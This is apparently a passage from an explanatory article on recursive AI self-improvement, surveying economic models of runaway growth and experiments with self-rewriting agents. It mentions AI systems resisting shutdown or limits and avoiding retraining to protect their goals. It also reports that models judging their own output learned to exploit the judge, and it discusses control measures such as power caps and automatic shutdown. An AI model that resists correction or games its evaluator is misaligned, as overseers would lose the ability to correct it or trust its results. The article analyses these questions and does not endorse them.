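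Some improvements also put the AI's goals at little risk. Turchin sorts self-improvement into levels such as hardware, learning, code and goals, with about 30 sublevels in all. Faster chips, new facts and new subroutines are fairly safe for the AI, while rewriting its core is not. If each sublevel doubled the AI's power and the gains multiplied, the total gain would be 2^30, or about a billion, without any recursion. This figure depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling, and a 20% gain per sublevel would give a factor of only about 240. Still, an AI that avoided retraining itself to protect its goals could become much more capable in safer ways.

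Salib replies that an AI might need to build a chip factory to get much better hardware, which would give people a chance to notice and intervene. This natural bottleneck would make limits that people impose easier to enforce, though it would help less if the AI could rent more existing chips.

Finally, people may improve AI themselves. Salib accepts that they could push it past human ability without help from a self-improving AI, and that competition between companies and countries encourages them to do so.

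### The time it takes to test a successor

Even an AI that decides to improve itself must test whether the new version is better, and small gains take many comparisons to confirm. In Turchin's example, a programmer expects a new version of a chess program to be 1% better than the last. Checking this takes more than 10,000 games between the two versions, or about a day on a home computer. If the new version wins 50.5% of the games and draws none, the programmer needs about 27,000 games before an equally good program would have only a 5% chance of doing as well.

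Turchin expects the necessary testing to grow exponentially as the AI becomes more complex. An AI that skips it will accumulate bugs and become unreliable.

This slows the process if the number of tests grows faster than the speed of the tester. Suppose the first round of tests takes a day and each version runs twice as fast as the last. After ten further versions, a round takes 58 days if each version needs three times as many tests as the last, but about 80 minutes if each needs one and a half times as many. Turchin accepts that nobody knows the real numbers.

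An AI with a lasting goal has its own reason to run these tests, since a faulty successor could ruin its plans. People would not have to force it to take the time. But an AI racing a rival might test less and accept the risk.

### Improvement without a single self

These arguments all assume an agent that decides whether to change itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to improve through many separate services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. One might propose a training method, another test it, and a third design a chip, while people decide which results to use. Better services speed up the development of the next ones, so the improvement is recursive, but no single system has to rewrite itself or pursue a lasting goal.

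In this picture, Omohundro's drives have no goal to arise from. A service that designs chips has no reason to prevent a shutdown after it delivers the design. The reluctance Salib describes also disappears, because the service has no goal of its own that a better successor could threaten. The software would resist a limit less, but it also would not hold back from improving itself on its own.

A self-improving company works in a similar way. Turchin's example is Google, which had built neural networks that design other neural networks, although people still had to do many of the steps. The speed at which people think limits how fast such a company can improve, so it has a reason to hand more decisions to software. A service that plans over months for a company starts to look like the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

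A company also has a lasting goal that more capable AI would serve. It uses its profits to hire better researchers, who build better products, which bring in more profits. Its owners and managers may resist a limit even if none of its software does.

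## Economic models: whether scarce computing power stops a runaway

When a company spends its profits on better AI, progress accelerates only if each round of improvement makes the next one bigger or quicker. Economists have long studied whether research in general speeds itself up this way, and several now apply their models to AI. The models show clearly what a runaway would require, but it is much less clear whether AI research meets those conditions, because AI companies publish few of the numbers needed to check.

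### Proportional gains and diminishing returns

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* expresses the thesis as an equation for exponential growth. If each version is intelligent enough to build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the original.

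The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that research rarely works like this. People make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more effort. For example, he points out that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If each gain in intelligence is a tenth smaller than the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level, however many versions follow.

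A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compares machine design with chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. It puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

These objections show that Chalmers's thesis needs evidence, but they don't show that improvement must slow down. Chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. If AI does the research, better software can supply the extra researchers.

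### The standard model

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a model that economists developed for research in general. If S is the quality of the software and E is the research effort, then

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to S every year, so the percentage growth in S shrinks over time.

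Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of the software is then proportional to

S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for a runaway. The ratio is called the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times the software doubles when research effort doubles once.

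This example sets β to 1 to show the effect of r. If r is 1.2, each doubling of the software raises its growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The example assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent progress in training efficiency. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would then take 45 months at a constant pace, 26 months if r is 1.2, and more than 11 years if r is 0.7.

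At r = 1.2, the formula produces infinitely good software in just under three years, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. This can't happen in reality. As the software approaches its physical ceiling, r has to fall below 1, though Forethought estimates that this ceiling is about 12 orders of magnitude away.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a slowdown. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

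Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. This paper and an earlier one from Forethought draw heavily on estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

The data behind these numbers are thin. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, and a count that leaves out neighbouring fields may give the wrong growth rate. Computing power also grew quickly during the same years. Some methods, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), bring large gains only on large training runs, so part of the progress credited to software may be due to more chips, which would make estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and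 this would make them too low.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r another way. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that both triple every year, which puts r at the borderline value of 1. But published estimates of software progress differ widely. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, r is 0.83, and if it grows tenfold, r is 2.1. The best available data therefore do not settle whether r is above or below 1.

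### Adding computing power

The standard model also leaves out the chips that researchers need to run experiments. A million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. A thoughtful researcher might learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a careless one does from ten, but would still need the computing power to run that one.

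Economists often combine the two inputs in this formula, where K is computing power and L is labour:

F = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The two halves mean that computing power and labour start with equal shares. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level and stays below it. If research speed is proportional to effort and the number of chips stays fixed, extra AI labour speeds up research as follows:

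| AI labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 16 | No limit | No limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example with ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), in which the maximum pace is around 30 times the current one.

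A low elasticity would prevent a runaway but not a burst of progress. Suppose AI labour became unlimited overnight, with σ at 0.8 and both λ and β at 1. Research would at first be 16 times as fast. But effort could not rise further without more chips, and each doubling of the software would halve its growth rate. After four doublings, growth would be back at its old rate and still falling. If the software had been doubling every 4.5 months, those four doublings would take about six months instead of 18, leaving regulators about a year less than they had planned for.

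### Why one data set gives two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They show that if σ is below 1, software alone can produce a runaway only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves. In that case a fixed staff of human researchers could also produce a runaway, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the shares are equal, r must exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

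The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year, 27 in all. Each observation includes estimates of wages, the rental price of chips, the number of employees and the computing power used for research. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee.

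In one specification they measured computing power in FLOP and found σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and labour good substitutes. In the other they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and found σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

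The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Suppose a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper, but the largest models come to need 100 times as many. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing. If computing is measured in FLOP, its price fell and its share of the budget grew, which is what happens when companies can swap other inputs for it. If it is measured in experiments, the share grew because the price rose and the company couldn't manage without them.

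The question is then whether a small experiment reveals what will work in a large model. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. A fixed advantage of this kind does not change the condition for a runaway, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, scarce computing power would become less and less of a limit. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

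The estimate for large experiments also rests on a very rough assumption. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The result could change a great deal if the true ratio varied over time, though not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

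The finding that the inputs are substitutes is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ below 1 implies a maximum speed in theory, but with equal shares that maximum would be more than 300 times the present speed, which is too high to protect anybody.

The value of σ matters a great deal to anyone who wants to impose limits. If it is close to zero, whoever controls the chips controls the pace of AI research, however many AI researchers a company runs. If it is well above 1, a company with a fixed number of chips could keep accelerating.

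### When growth cannot become infinite

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, start from a more general question: under what conditions could capability become infinite in a finite time? Let I be capability and a(I) the speed at which it grows:

dI/dt = a(I)

Growing by a small amount dI takes a time of dI/a(I). The time needed to get from the starting level I₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

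T = ∫ dI/a(I), from I₀ to ∞

If this integral diverges, meaning that it grows without limit, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time.

A simple case is a(I) = I^p, with capability starting at I = 1. If p is greater than 1, the integral of 1/a(I) from 1 to infinity is 1/(p − 1). With time in years, capability becomes infinite after one year if p is 2 and after five years if p is 1.2. If p is exactly 1, the integral up to any level I is ln(I), which has no upper limit, so capability grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If p is below 1, growth is slower still. In the standard model, p equals 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.

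A cap on inputs could make the integral diverge. Suppose a limit on a data centre's electricity keeps capability from ever growing by more than 3 points a year. The system would then need at least 100 years to gain 300 points, however intelligent it became. Jafari and colleagues propose enforcing such a bound with power caps, limits on data throughput and evaluation gates, and an automatic shutdown if the system crosses a threshold.

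The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee holds only if the cap bounds a(I). A limit on electricity bounds improvement only if better software cannot keep getting more improvement from each joule. Landauer's limit is too far away to stop such gains soon, and it does not determine how much a system can learn from each bit.

Keeping capability from becoming infinite in a finite time is also a weak form of safety, because exponential growth meets that standard even when capability doubles every day.

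Jafari and colleagues want operators to estimate p from their own records by comparing how fast capability grows with how high it is. The result depends on where the scale starts. If a score rises from 10 to 20 while its yearly gain doubles, p is 1. Adding 10 points to every score, so that it rises from 20 to 30 with the same gains, changes p to 1.7. Jafari and colleagues fix the zero point by convention, which makes an alarm based on p hard to rely on.

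### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

r × (proportional gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of software progress) > 1

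This calculation sets r to 1. Epoch's data suggest a gain of about 6.5 points each time software efficiency increases by a factor of about 2.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. At that rate, one point gained would lead to a little under 0.6 of a further point, then about 0.3 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points before the effect dies out. The researchers conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

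The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, he used the same model to argue that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Taken at face value, the engineers' answer implies that it needs to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. On those figures, the loop would need to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the difference between these results therefore depends on how far one trusts people's estimates of their own productivity.

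Naam supports his case with figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. The small increase may partly reflect a shortage of chips for experiments, and the figures do not measure whether the experiments were better chosen. Naam also sees no sign so far that progress has sped up beyond its earlier trend. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why this is weak evidence. In its model, feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, and rising research difficulty can later end the process.

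Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion also depends on its inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

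The 9% is also an average. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 1% and each of the last eight by 18%, the average would be the same, but the loop would now be sustaining itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close to it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in November 2026 with an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references.

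Naam's number seems a reasonable reading of the evidence up to mid-2026, but it is a poor basis for predicting 2027, because that would mean treating the fastest-changing quantity as fixed.

### A million copies of the same researcher

In an October essay, Naam disputed the assumption that more AI researchers bring proportionately more progress. Chan and colleagues' average for λ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Naam considers this far too high. In the experiments he reviewed, adding agents that work in parallel helped solve many problems sooner but helped much less with harder ones. The gains were logarithmic or weaker, so each doubling of the number of agents added no more than the previous doubling.

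Returns this low would stop a runaway. Suppose 1,024 agents produce 10 units of research, and each doubling of their number adds one unit. Suppose also that each doubling of the software doubles the number of agents, and that each takes 10% more research than the last. The first doubling of agents raises output by 10%, just enough to keep up with the extra research needed. The next raises it by only 9%, and progress slows from then on. The eleventh doubling of the software takes 30% longer than the first.

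Chan and colleagues' value for λ does look too high, because researchers who work at the same time usually get in each other's way. Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. But if r stays the same, the value matters less than Naam suggests. With λ at 1, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. Naam's argument is stronger if returns are logarithmic, because then no fixed λ describes them and r falls as the number of agents grows.

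Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that offers some support for this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run.

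These experiments mostly add copies of the same model, whereas a self-improving system would also produce better models. If a thousand mediocre researchers cannot replace one brilliant one, extra copies add little compared with a more intelligent model. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason r might be higher than estimated. Naam expects that a self-sustaining loop would need conceptual breakthroughs, and he leaves open whether groups of agents can make them. OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run, but the number of agents does not show how much the last 9,000 contributed.

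### What the models leave out

Most of these economic models assume that AI improves continuously, but a new AI model takes time to train. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, about as long as some current training runs. Even if four successive generations improve the software 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, the total improvement after a year is 1,024-fold. Growth that continues this way is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Companies can shorten the wait between generations by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows by how much.

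A single number for software also hides the parts that AI cannot improve. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, because the other stage still needs as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gaps to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI learns to improve the remaining part. They also consider a case in which AI improves rapidly at narrow tasks, such as optimizing code and solving mathematical problems, but much less at work where answers are hard to check. AI research might then speed up without a similar gain in drug development.

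Holding the number of chips fixed simplifies the equations, but companies will buy more. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this money loop could push the total feedback above the threshold even if the software loop alone does not reach it. The money loop is slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take years to build. It also depends on public consent. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

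An AI company could measure some of the missing numbers directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

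Even good measurements would only cover research done while the supply of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training computation. With 10 units of computation, raising software quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI worked like this, a cap on chips would soon stop the gains from software as well. But researchers may have developed methods that need large machines because they had large machines. Under a lasting cap, people and AI systems would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small ones, so the cap might become less effective over the years.

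## Experiments with systems that change themselves

Economic models require a number for how much one improvement contributes to the next, and researchers can observe this directly in experiments. They let a system rewrite some of its parts, keep the others fixed, and record how much it improves. If the gains stop, they can change one of the fixed parts to see whether it was limiting further gains.

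### Models that mark their own work

In the simplest loop, a language model criticises its own answer and tries again, while its weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, they found that models without outside feedback largely could not correct their own reasoning, and that trying could make their answers worse.

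Later work has refined this result without overturning it. Unaided self-correction helps somewhat when a model rechecks an explicit requirement, but much less when it reconsiders open-ended reasoning. In the Mirror Loop study, models from three companies criticised their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. Real change fell by 55% over the rounds, and the models mostly reworded their answers. After a single outside check in the third round, they made real changes again. Almost every new system of this kind in the survey now uses an outside check, such as running the code the model wrote.

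Researchers also learned to ask how much of a gain comes from the feedback itself. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in two independent attempts 51% of the time, even if it learns nothing between them. The survey warns that extra attempts can therefore make feedback look more useful than it is.

Shumailov and colleagues studied a loop that changes the weights. They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output undergo model collapse, the decay that Zenil's theorem describes. Later experiments avoided the collapse by mixing in real data, or by controlling which examples were used for training and basing the reward on something outside the model. According to the survey, no practical system has to be purely closed, but nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

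Training can be unstable even with a sound evaluator. The survey describes an experiment by Lin in which models learned to program based on whether their code passed tests. Their success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. They started with one simple coding agent, a program that let a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite its own code, including its tools, instructions and the order of its steps.

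In each round, a fixed search procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt 200. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

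Zhang and colleagues held constant the language model, the tests, and the rules for running the archive and choosing parents. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. The average gain was about 0.4 percentage points per round, but two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

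The useful changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the first agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, but a later one could replace a few lines. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed, and tested them on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
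|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the row where the starting agent writes every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, although the improver never got better. The other 11 points were the recursive part of the gain, which came from letting the improver improve. That run cost more than twice as much ($22,000 compared with about $10,000). Spending more on the fixed improver might have narrowed the gap, although its gains had tapered off early. The share of new agents that could still edit code is a better sign of recursion. It was 51.3% in the full system, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

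These scores are also somewhat noisy. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result does not depend on one lucky run. They acknowledge that SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data. The model that proposed improvements also had access to the hidden tests used for grading, but a manual inspection found no sign that agents had tailored their code to those tests.

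The fixed language model limited the system's performance. When Zhang and colleagues connected the best SWE-bench agent to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent scored 59.5% without further changes to its code. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0%. The starting agent did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.0%), so the newer model helped only when the code around it was good.

The improvements the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred less well to other models. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Gains this small suggest that many of the improvements suited only o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues count the results as evidence that the improvements are general.

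### Letting more of the system change

Other designs differ mainly in which agent does the rewriting and how they choose the next parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best agent so far always edits the code. The "best agent is always the parent" row in the table is for an imitation of this approach. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants do, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Its designers prove that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this quantity would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from a few descendants. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its tools while working on a task.

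The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that decided what to improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that step part of the code the agent may rewrite. This matters most outside programming. Getting better at programming also makes an agent better at rewriting its own program, but getting better at a task such as reviewing papers may not.

The new system matched the older one on Polyglot, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. Agents that had developed on those two tasks were good at producing agents for an unrelated one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes improvements, which is more direct evidence of getting better at making improvements than a rising test score. But the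 language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parent agents stayed fixed. *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives a round-by-round log for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. A harness is everything around the model, such as its prompts, tools and memory. In each round, a judge accepted or rejected two proposed changes to the harness, and at most one was kept. The average score on 48 tasks rose from 0.156 to 0.204, then 0.221, then 0.225, and the judge rejected every proposal in the next two rounds.

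A later harness reached 0.305, so those numbers were not a ceiling. One of the changes that mattered most came in the thirteenth and last round. The measurements also depended on the settings. When the researchers doubled the amount of text the model could take in, the same harness's score fell from 0.305 to 0.269, a bigger change than the second and third rounds had produced together.

### Discoveries that reached Google's chips

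Most of the gains in these experiments were not used outside the laboratory. However, AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, found improvements that Google used in its own AI infrastructure. According to the survey, this is the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

A person starts each search by writing a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it, and an evaluator that scores other programs. Language models produce variations on the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best go back into the pool. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used the system on mathematical problems, compares this loop to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system may also keep several separate populations so that one early success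 does not crowd out every other idea.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, and matrix multiplication routines among the things AlphaEvolve has optimized. Training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a faster routine lets the same chips train the next model in less time.

This is a feedback loop, but it may be a weak one. Suppose a faster routine shortens a 100-day training run by 1%. The next model is ready a day earlier, but unless it is also better at finding such routines, the gain ends there, as it does when a compiler compiles itself. The chip also limits how fast a routine can run. If a routine already uses a chip at 80% of its maximum speed, rewriting it can make it at most 1.25 times as fast. A better circuit design can raise that maximum, but only after someone manufactures the new chip.

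AlphaEvolve searches for programs but does not redesign its own evaluator; people do that. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. For problems like these, faster chips would not remove the bottleneck of experts' time.

### Four rounds of training without people

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) let agents work on a model's weights. The agents had to post-train a model with 30 billion parameters for a public logic-puzzle competition with about 4,000 entries. Post-training gives a model that already has general abilities further training for particular tasks.

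Eight agents worked in parallel in each round. One repeated the standard recipe to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, for example to the mix of training data. A "meta agent" then rewrote the instructions for the next round. The agents could change the data and the training recipe, but not the base model, the original copy of the training code, or the evaluation. The meta agent also had to follow a fixed set of rules, which made the competition's public leaderboard the final authority. The scores went as follows:

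| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The gain on the leaderboard fell from 0.02 per round to 0.01. The system finished in eighth place, just below the best human entry at 0.87.

In the third round, the agents raised the internal score by training the model on equation puzzles, where it looked weakest. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The meta agent then told the agents to look for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if the internal score fell. In the fourth round, the leaderboard score rose and the internal score fell.

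This episode shows the value of an evaluator that the system cannot change. Judged by the internal score alone, the third round was the best, and the system would have kept going in the wrong direction. Shi and colleagues regard the episode as a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That seems to overstate it, since the fixed rules already required the meta agent to trust the leaderboard and to use the gap between the two scores to judge how reliable the internal one was.

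The campaign ran only once, and the last gain of 0.01 could be chance. By the second round, the meta agent had concluded that results varied too much for small internal gains to mean anything. The agents also saw their leaderboard results after every round, so the leaderboard was a less independent test than data they had never consulted.

The process was also not fully recursive. Each round started again from the original training code, and the model it produced did no research in the next round. Only the instructions accumulated. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished work, but unnoticed changes piled up and made the results impossible to compare. The system worked better when they kept more of it fixed. They later ran the same process on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human entries for comparison, so those runs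 show only that the process can be completed at that size.

### Research questions without a score

A competition supplies a score, but much research also requires deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

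The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and credits for renting chips. They could change their plans, code and experiments, but not the underlying model or the question. The authors gave one paper 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, and rejected both.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

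The agents lacked judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

The agents also had help from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft. It never accepted a draft and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but neither started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that this kind of reviewer may be useful for training better researchers, if it could reliably recognise good research. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

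Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and the resulting paper had similar faults. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in a little over two days. To try something closer to self-improvement, they also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' harness after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems.

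Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. No person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original research had taken months, although the unspent budgets suggest that time was not the main problem. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that AI companies might make most of their progress on tasks that do have a score, in which case these failures would slow them much less.

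### Stronger evaluators, larger gains

The survey finds the same pattern across its 1,250 papers. It ranks evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Tests that run code come second, since code can pass every test and still be wrong. Trained judges are less reliable, and a model's confidence in its own answer is the least reliable. The systems that have improved most tend to use evaluators near the top of the ranking. In some loops where a model judges its own output, the model has learned to exploit the judge.

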